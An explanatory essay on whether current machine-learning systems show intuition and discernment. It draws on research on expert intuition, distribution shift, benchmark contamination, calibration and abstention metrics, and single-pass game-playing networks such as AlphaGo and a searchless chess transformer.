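# Whether current machine-learning systems can exercise discernment and intuition

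## What do discernment and intuition mean, and how could a machine show them?

Intuition is fast judgement that a person reaches by recognising a pattern, without working through explicit steps. Discernment is the ability to tell what is sound, relevant or worthwhile from what is not, including noticing when one's own judgement is unreliable. A chess master who sees a good move at a glance shows intuition. An editor who finds the one strong article in a pile, and who passes the piece on physics to somebody who knows physics, shows discernment. People often say that artificial intelligence lacks both because it calculates rather than judges. Checking whether this is true of current systems requires testable definitions. Psychologists had done much of the work of defining intuition in this way well before these systems existed.

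### Intuition as recognition

The best-known account of intuition comes from Herbert Simon, who studied human thinking partly by writing computer programs that imitated it. According to Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. On this account, a doctor who looks at a patient and thinks of a diagnosis is doing the same kind of thing as anyone who spots a friend in a crowd. People know the face at once but cannot list the features they recognized it by.

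Much of the evidence comes from chess. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than one in twenty. They also cite a finding that results in speed chess, at about 5 seconds a move, share 81% of their variance with ratings from standard chess, at about 180 seconds a move. This is a correlation of 0.9, so the best players in standard chess are mostly also the best in speed chess. Strong players may also calculate faster than weak ones, however, so the finding doesn't show that recognition makes up 81% of chess skill. Having less time does lower the standard of play, though perhaps not by much. Simon judged that a master who plays many weaker opponents at once, moving almost entirely by recognition, plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

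Simon saw no obstacle to a machine doing the same. He modelled recognition as a store of "productions", rules that each specify an action to take when a certain pattern is present. Critics thought this too simple. A chess position contains many familiar patterns, each suggesting a move, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, among others, complained that Simon had not explained how a player chooses among them. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose studies of chess masters had started this line of research, held that intuition also combines old elements into new solutions. This matters for machines because a system that could only look up stored answers would fail at the first position unlike any in its store.

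### Fire commanders and officer candidates

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire crew commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. The option came from a stock of patterns built up over ten years or more, and the commander tested it by imagining what would happen if the crew carried it out. If it seemed to work, the crew went ahead. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to fix it, and moved to the next most plausible option only when that failed. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision.

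In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's book on the research, Collins (2019) reports that the pattern fitted around 80% of the fireground decisions Klein's team examined. Collins also objects, fairly it seems, that the evidence comes from interviews and observation and mainly shows that experts can handle situations that novices can't. It doesn't show whether a simple rule, or a person with basic training, would have decided just as well.

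Daniel Kahneman's early experience suggested the opposite. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. He later called this the illusion of validity. He went on to study intuitions that go wrong in regular ways, and the standard example is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half the students at some of the most selective American universities answered incorrectly, as did up to 90% elsewhere.

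### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for where they disagreed and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that an intuition deserves trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

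Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, the whole position is visible, and players usually suffer for a bad move within the same game. A serious player gets this feedback thousands of times. Picking individual stocks for the long run meets neither condition. If public information did predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up the price, so experienced pickers have little left to recognise. The feedback is also poor, because results take years to arrive and reflect luck and the general state of the market as well as any skill. Some pickers will still do well by chance and learn to trust a skill they do not have. Kahneman and Klein base this contrast more on the argument about prices than on trading data, although they also cite a review that lists stockbrokers among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

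An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker depends heavily on chance, yet good players learn to recognise favourable bets. Plentiful feedback is not enough to develop sound intuition, because it can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his hunches seemed correct.

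Feeling certain doesn't show that an intuition is right either. A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one, and confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise evaluating an intuition by the person's environment and history of practice, and giving little weight to how sure the person feels.

In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from personality-test profiles, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models almost always diagnosed more accurately than the clinicians they copied. They used no extra information, but they applied the clinician's own policy the same way every time, which the clinician did not. A later review of 136 comparisons between expert and mechanical prediction found the mechanical method better in 63, the experts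 better in 8, and no difference in the other 65. So long before language models existed, very crude machines could match or beat experienced people at some kinds of judgement, especially where the cues were weak and people were inconsistent.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often sort thinking into two kinds. System 1 thinking, such as noticing from a friend's voice on the phone that they are tired, is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. System 2 thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24, is slow, deliberate and effortful. Intuition belongs to System 1, and checking an intuition belongs to System 2. Klein's fire commanders use both when an option comes to mind automatically and they then deliberately imagine how it would play out.

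The labels "System 1" and "System 2" are handy, but they assume that speed, ease, lack of awareness and lack of control go together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that nobody has shown this. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay about their argument, describes the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem as uncontrollable, because no experiment has got people to think of a different figure first. Yet the answer is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who means to solve the problem, so it combines a feature assigned to System 1 with one assigned to System 2.

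Defenders have narrowed the theory in response. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) accept that some criticisms apply to some versions of the theory. Their own version rests on autonomy, meaning that a fast process runs by itself and produces a default answer, which slower reasoning may override. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature predicts nothing if it doesn't correlate with other features. They also point out that several defenders still describe System 1 as fast and effortless.

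Experiments have weakened the idea that answering a tricky question correctly requires slow thought. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews studies in which people answer each question twice, first under a tight deadline, while holding something else in memory, or both, and then with as much time as they like. People who end up right were usually right the first time. Other experiments measure how much accuracy falls when people have less chance to deliberate. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, average accuracy across a range of classic puzzles fell only from 62% to 52%. Deliberation still helps somewhat, and De Neys concedes that experimenters can't be sure that a hurried person did no deliberating at all.

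Anyone who tests a machine should therefore record separately how quickly an answer came, whether written steps preceded it, and whether it was right.

### The parts of discernment

Research on discernment is more scattered, and much of it uses other terms for it. Three abilities cover most of what people mean by the word.

A discerning person can tell better from worse, for instance which of two research proposals is more promising. They also notice what matters, such as the one symptom that changes the diagnosis or the clause that makes a contract dangerous. And they recognise the limits of their own judgement, and wait, ask or decline when a question is beyond them.

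Two of these closely resemble faculties in a scheme from Google DeepMind. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties. One is attention, which they define as the ability to focus on particular aspects of what one perceives, of one's thoughts or of the task. Another is metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. Ranking has no single counterpart in the list, perhaps because what counts as better varies so much between fields.

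People recognize some of their own limits better than others, which matters when they serve as the standard for machines. Physicians sometimes notice something odd about a patient, realize that the case fits no familiar category, and start a deliberate search. Telling one's good hunches from one's bad ones requires looking inward and is much harder, and Kahneman and Klein think that even experts do it poorly. They add that expertise can be uneven within a profession. An auditor may be expert on unpaid invoices but weak at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the expertise stops.

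### What a system does and what a person feels

So far both words have had a functional sense, which concerns only what a person or system does. Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that they measure what a system can accomplish and leave aside how it does so. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) also defines metacognition functionally, as the use of information about a system's own states and outputs to regulate what it does next, and does not include a human-like mind in the definition.

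Many people mean more than that. *Hunches that matter* (2025), on hunches in medicine, quotes a definition of intuitive judgement as a "subjective experience" of a fast and mostly nonconscious process that can detect probabilities accurately. We can test whether the judgements are accurate, but no score shows whether there is an experience. *Intuition and Taste in the Age of AI*, an essay on professional judgement from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes discernment as the attentive work of joining intuition with taste, a felt sense of what fits. It also ties good judgement to caring about the outcome, which it treats as a human responsibility for now. In this sense, a machine could give excellent advice for years and still show no discernment, because nothing was at stake for it.

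The two senses are easy to confuse. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asserts that language models lack metacognition entirely and cannot track how reliable their own representations are. *AI Awareness* (2025) finds rudimentary metacognitive monitoring in current systems. If the dispute is about felt doubt, no experiment on outputs will settle it. But how well a system tracks its own reliability can be measured, so it is risky to claim that the ability is totally absent. The contrast with humans also looks too flattering to humans, given what Kahneman and Klein say about experts.

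### How a model reaches an answer

In machine learning, a model is a trained system. Most current models are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, works out how each number contributed to the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks whose answers a computer can check. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date.

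A forward pass is one run of an input through the trained network. The network takes in text or an image as numbers, and its layers transform them in sequence to produce an output, with no written reasoning in between. In a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token. The program selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes.

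Some developers build models to judge in a single pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) surveys such systems, which sort email, choose tools or rate urgency without writing any text. One comes from a company that describes its goal as machine intuition. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) presents a model that takes a description of a situation, a question and a set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It typically takes 36 milliseconds for short requests.

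A reasoning model, by contrast, is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input to later passes, so the model can build on earlier results as a person does with pencil and paper. However, the written steps did not necessarily produce the answer. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* points out that human deliberation has several functions, including generating a response and justifying one. A model's text might likewise justify an answer that the first pass had already favoured.

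The psychological labels "System 1" and "System 2" fit large language models badly. Roitman calls the models System 2 machines because they produce text slowly, one token after another. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) likens them to System 1 because they are fast, fluent and associative and lack a means of correcting themselves. Each comparison relies on different features of the two systems. Melnikoff and Bargh had described roughly the same problem in people, whose mental processes don't always combine the features that are supposed to occur together.

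Kahneman and Klein's two conditions carry over better to machines. Training is practice with feedback, on a scale that no person could match. A model's quick judgements should be good where the training examples contained regular cues and dependable answers, and poor where the cues were absent or the feedback rewarded the wrong thing, as it did for the typhoid doctor. This prediction is extrapolated from human experts, and machines might not follow it closely, since Goldberg's models did better than his clinicians on the same cues.

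### What to test

To test intuition, an examiner can demand an immediate answer, forbid written steps, and compare the result with that of experts under a time limit. De Neys's two-answer design also works for models: the model answers at once, then again after reasoning, and the difference shows how much the reasoning added. An examiner can control this test more tightly with a model than with a person, because a model can be confined to one forward pass but a person can't be stopped from thinking. The questions must be new, because otherwise a model may be recalling a particular item from its training data, which is not the pattern recognition Simon had in mind.

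To test whether a model can rank options, the examiner needs pairs whose true order is known but hidden from the model, such as two experiments, one of which later worked. When no outcome exists, the examiner has to use expert opinion instead, and a high score then means that the model agrees with experts, who may be wrong. To test whether a model can pick out what matters, the examiner needs altered versions of the same case. The model's answer should change when the decisive fact changes, but not when only an irrelevant detail does.

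To show that it sees its limits, a machine must state its confidence with each answer or be allowed to decline. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, single out metacognitive sensitivity, psychologists' term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is equally confident in every answer has no metacognitive sensitivity, no matter how many it gets right.

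Every such test also needs a human comparison group and a decision about what is being tested. A model usually works inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system and giving people the same instructions and tools. Their human baseline would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That baseline suits a question about general ability, but a test of whether a model can judge a burning building should compare it with fire commanders.

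## How are robustness, unfamiliar inputs and calibrated uncertainty measured?

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the examples a model learned from and those it has to judge. A model that keeps judging well across such a shift has probably learned the cues that matter, but one that doesn't may still show discernment by lowering its confidence. Researchers measure these two abilities separately, mostly with simple arithmetic.

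### How new cases can differ from the training data

Suppose a model checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. Its training cases come from a distribution P, which assigns a probability to every combination of an image x and a correct diagnosis y. The cases it is used on come from a distribution Q, and a shift exists whenever P and Q differ. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes a model's error in use as its error on P plus an extra term for the move from P to Q. Ordinary testing on held-back examples from P does not measure the extra term.

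In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule linking inputs to answers, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital might buy a scanner that produces grainier images, but any given image still deserves the same diagnosis. In a label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Pneumonia might rise from 5% of patients in summer to 30% in winter, while infected lungs look the same. In a concept shift, the rule P(y | x) itself changes. Radiologists might adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that some images no longer count as cases.

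Label shift, a change in how common each label is, can make a model's probabilities wrong even when no single image looks unusual. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from people with pneumonia and on 10% of the rest. If 5% of patients have the disease in summer and 30% in winter, a patient with the shadow has about a 30% chance of having pneumonia in summer and about a 77% chance in winter. A model that had learned the summer figure perfectly would greatly underestimate the risk in winter.

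Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change, since a hospital with a different scanner often has different patients too. Zhao warns that naming a shift does not establish that the part assumed to be stable really is. He also describes how a model can rely on a shortcut. If the sickest patients are all X-rayed on a portable machine, marks left by that machine will predict pneumonia well. When every training hospital follows this practice, nothing in the data shows that the marks are irrelevant.

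### Robustness and effective robustness

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when its inputs change in ways that should not change the correct answer. The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy from an ordinary test to an altered one. The alterations can be synthetic, such as adding fog or blur to a photograph, or natural, such as taking new photographs of the same kinds of object.

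A small drop in accuracy captures part of discernment, because a model that ignores irrelevant changes is in some sense picking out what is relevant. But a small drop alone is easy to achieve. A model that answers "healthy" for every X-ray has no drop as long as the share of healthy patients stays the same, so a good test also includes changes that should alter the answer.

Comparing drops between models has another problem, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points against 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they ask how accurate a model should be after the shift, given its ordinary accuracy:

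effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

β is a trend fitted to many standard models. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 70% after the shift, the first model's effective robustness is +5 points. If standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy typically get 81%, the second model's effective robustness is −5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. One of their shifts used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the standard ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new pictures are not simply harder. Most methods meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this usually gained the more accurate models only a point or two on new photographs.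 Robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

An intervention can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. One video test scored each model on the worst of several nearly identical frames. On this test, classifiers trained to withstand deliberately misleading images averaged 6.7 points above the trend. Yet versions of one common network trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the test than the same network without the training. They were above the trend only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy with and without the intervention.

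The method works only if there is a trend to fit. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained or tested thousands of models and often found a very tight trend. Across 219 ImageNet models, ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, once both were put on a suitable scale. The trend broke down on images of breast tissue from a hospital outside the training set, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

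### When an input counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. Identifying such inputs was fairly easy when a model had learned only from a million labelled photographs, but it is much harder for models trained on a large part of the internet. This difficulty also complicates the finding that varied training data improves robustness, because the extra data may teach a model to cope with novelty or may just contain the supposedly novel inputs.

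*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations for CLIP, a model that links images to text. CLIP had seemed robust because it recognised objects in drawings and paintings as well as in photographs. The researchers trained one version on 57 million images filtered to leave only photographs, and another on 57 million images chosen at random from the same web collection, including drawings. The two were about equally accurate on photographs. On drawings and other artwork, the photographs-only version scored 18% and the other 40%, so much of the apparent robustness came from having seen artwork in training.

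Text has the same problem, and it is harder to spot. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, for semantic duplicates, which pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every question in MBPP, a test of basic programming. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They separately mixed duplicates of some questions from a reasoning test into further training at a rate of 4 items in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on the test's other questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

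Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test set private stops only the test questions themselves from leaking into training. A model may still have trained on the published case reports used to write the questions, or on accounts of later events that reveal the answer to a supposed prediction. The questions may also be new but follow a familiar template. To check for templates, they recommend choosing harmless changes, such as new names and numbers, before scoring, and reporting scores with and without them.

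Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most frontier models. Even with full access, it would be unclear which data counts as the training distribution, because each stage of training uses different data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding request in a strange format. The request may resemble text from the first stage but nothing in the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails, it may have learned the relevant knowledge but not identified what the user wants.

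Researchers can still make a case that a test is unfamiliar. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six image distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They gave three kinds of evidence that these are less familiar to web-trained models than the older blur and noise tests. The old distortions were easy to find in a web-scale image collection, models did much worse on the new ones, and the new images were statistically further from the web collection (a distance of about 70, against 40 for the old test). Difficulty is the weakest evidence of the three, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

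Comparing models with people is also difficult because nobody has a list of everything a person has seen. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead define unfamiliarity by how hard people find distorted images. They convert human accuracies to log-odds, then divide the drop caused by a distortion by the normal spread of human accuracy on clean images. This puts all distortions on one scale and needs no access to training data. But a distortion that people find hard may be common in a model's training data, so the scale cannot show that the distortion is new to the model.

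### Calibration and three ways to score confidence

To recognise the limits of its judgement, a model needs confidence that tracks how often it is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three sources for a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to tokens, a figure it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated by one and badly calibrated by another, so evaluators have to specify which they used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports they examined on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

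Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, give the same answers to ten questions, getting seven right and three wrong. Ada puts 70% confidence on every answer. Ben puts 95% on each answer that turns out right and 85% on each that turns out wrong.

| | Confidence when right (7 answers) | Confidence when wrong (3 answers) | Expected calibration error | Brier score (0 to 1) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
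| Ada | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.219 | 1 |

**Expected calibration error.** To calculate this, an examiner sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

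Ada has one bin, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so her error is zero. Ben's 95% bin has a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, and his 85% bin has a gap of 0.85. His error is the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

Ada's perfect score shows a weakness of the measure, because she has no idea which of her answers are wrong. Anyone who knows their overall success rate could score as well by giving it as their confidence in every answer. The score also depends on how the bins are chosen. If one bin covered everything from 80% to 100%, Ben's error would fall to 0.22. Small samples distort the score too. A forecaster whose answers each have a 70% chance of being right will get exactly seven out of ten only about 27% of the time and will otherwise look miscalibrated, so real tests need far more than ten answers.

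**The Brier score.** This is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Ada scores 0.09 on each right answer and 0.49 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.210. Ben scores nearly 0 when he is right and 0.7225 when he is wrong, for an average of 0.219.

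The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an answer has a probability q of being right but states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. With q at 70%, an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the expected loss to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Absolute error lacks this property, because the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by being honest and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

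The same algebra explains the near tie between Ada and Ben. Within a group of answers given equal confidence, the Brier score is the sum of two penalties, one for miscalibration and one for uncertainty the forecaster failed to resolve. Ada's 0.210 comes entirely from unresolved uncertainty, and Ben's 0.219 entirely from miscalibration. A reader therefore cannot tell from a single Brier score which problem a forecaster has.

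Brier scores also come in two versions that are easy to confuse. The yes/no version above runs from 0 to 1. For questions with several options, many researchers add up the squared errors over all the options, which gives a range from 0 to 2. With two options, this score is exactly double the yes/no score. Spreading probability evenly gives 0.25 on the yes/no version, and 0.5 with two options or 0.75 with four on the many-option version. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the many-option version to compare 30 models. It reports a score of 0.349 for a fast decision model called Jev, which would be worse than constant 50% guesses on the yes/no scale but is respectable on the many-option scale.

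**AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is one way to measure metacognitive sensitivity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one came with more confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties conventionally counting as half. Ben's seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs, and you would win the bet on all of them, so his AUROC is 1. Ada's pairs are all ties, so hers is 0.5.

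AUROC comes closest to measuring the ability to tell one's good hunches from one's bad ones. However, it uses only the order of the confidences, so Ben would still score 1 if he halved all of his. The score also depends on the mix of questions. A model may get a high AUROC by giving higher confidence to simple sums than to obscure history, even if it is no more confident in its correct history answers than in its wrong ones.

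Ben's problem is easier to fix. Anyone with a long enough record of his answers could learn that "85%" from Ben means "probably wrong" and adjust the number. Adjusting Ada's figure would not show which of her answers to doubt. But someone who has to act on a single forecast without such a record would be safer with Ada. All this assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. When they don't, calibration can fail, as it did for the pneumonia model, which was perfectly calibrated in summer but not in winter.

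### Declining to answer

Confidence becomes useful when a model can decline to answer or pass a question to someone else, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. The examiner ranks answers by confidence, removes the least confident ones, and plots accuracy against coverage, the share of questions still answered. If Ben withholds one of his three 85% answers, his accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. Withholding two raises it to 88%, and withholding all three raises it to 100%, at 70% coverage. Ada can only withhold answers at random, so her accuracy stays at 70% on average.

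Abstention therefore raises accuracy only to the extent that the model is less confident when it is wrong. High accuracy means little unless coverage is also reported. As Zhao notes, a medical model that abstains on every image from a new scanner may be very accurate on the images it accepts but of little use to the hospital that bought the scanner.

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining earns nothing. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). If a wrong answer loses three points, that threshold is 75%. If it loses nothing, the model should always guess. Many benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so they reward guessing and cannot show whether a model abstains when it should.

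Abstaining is sometimes the wrong response to uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty in the question, such as missing context, from gaps in the model's knowledge. They suggest abstaining in the first case and looking up information or training the model further in the second. Standard confidence scores don't distinguish between the two, so they don't measure this part of discernment.

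### Choosing the people to compare with

A model's score is usually judged against people's scores, but the comparison may be with the average person, the best person or a majority vote. Suppose five people each answer 20 yes/no questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting any question right. A model that gets 15 right beats the average person, who gets 14. But the top scorer of the five will get about 16 on average, through luck alone, since all five are equally skilled. If the five vote on each question and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right on about 17. In practice people share many of their mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this.

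The crowd median is the majority answer for yes/no questions and the middle forecast for probabilities. If five people give an event a 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance and it happens, their yes/no Brier scores average 0.132, while the median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. A model that beats most individuals can easily score worse than their median. It would be fairer to let the model pool several of its own answers as well.

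Experts are a stricter baseline in most fields, but only if the examiner chooses them for their record and not just their experience. Even a well-chosen expert may have no advantage on a strange enough task. Li and colleagues compared models with 19 university students on distorted images that nobody has years of practice at recognising, such as a bird in a mosaic of other pictures. They reported that the best models matched or beat the best students, which is a much stronger claim than beating the average student.

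Human scores depend on the test conditions as well as on who is tested. The students had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 more to choose among 16 categories, with bonuses for doing well. These conditions suit a comparison of quick human judgement with an image classifier that answers in one forward pass, but they would be a poor test of what people can recognise when they take their time. None of the scores in this section takes account of speed, so they are evidence about intuition only when the examiner also limits the time or the reasoning.

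A model can be as accurate as people but make different mistakes. To compare mistakes, Li and colleagues use a measure called error consistency. If two observers are each right 90% of the time, by chance they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. Error consistency is their agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 91% of items, it is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Xu and colleagues argue that models should be judged against how much people agree with one another. When people's own errors are unrelated, there is no shared human pattern for a model to match.

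## Can models judge well without reasoning step by step?

Board games gave researchers an early way to measure how well a network can judge in a single forward pass. A game program can choose its move from the network's output alone, or it can also search through possible continuations first. Running the same network with and without search shows how much the search adds.

### How AlphaGo combined quick judgement with search

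In the board game Go, a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo handled this problem with two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and a value network estimates who will win from that position.

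The team first trained a policy network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions held back from training, the network picked the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Each prediction took about 3 milliseconds. The team then trained a copy of the network to win more often by having it play earlier versions of itself. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

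The team first trained the value network on complete human games from the Go server. It memorised their results, because many training positions came from the same game and shared one result. Its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. To fix this, the team had the stronger policy network play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. One pass through the retrained value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the same policy network and averaging the results, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

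During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest total of

average evaluation so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Early on, the search mostly tries moves with a high P. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and the choice of move depends more on the evaluations. To evaluate a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that a cruder policy plays to the end. When the search is over, the program plays the move it tried most often. With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

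Similarly, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen says, in a remark quoted in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, that he can usually feel the right move immediately and that he then spends the rest of his time checking it.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of the previous decade, 4–1 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). The match is best remembered for AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis points out in a text for the Barbican Centre that anyone can play an original move by choosing at random, but a move is creative only if it also works. Move 37 helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo's developers said afterwards that its policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Imitating human experts would therefore almost never have produced it.

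Move 37 shows that a program can find a good move that experts would overlook. It is weaker evidence of intuition, because AlphaGo chose the move after a long search. The value network's quick evaluations presumably helped, but the move alone doesn't show how much. Move 37 is also a single example that people picked out afterwards. Amateurs have since beaten strong Go programs with unusual play.

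### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess model that doesn't search through future moves. They took 10 million human games from the site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those estimates. The largest version had 270 million adjustable numbers.

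The network takes a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. The program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning. It never examines the opponent's replies. Small networks trained to name the best move directly solved 66% of a set of puzzles, against 83% for small networks that rated every move. Most of the gap seems to arise because rating every move provides more training examples.

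The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required a full sequence of correct moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, using search, solved 95.6%, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only about 1% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain the score.

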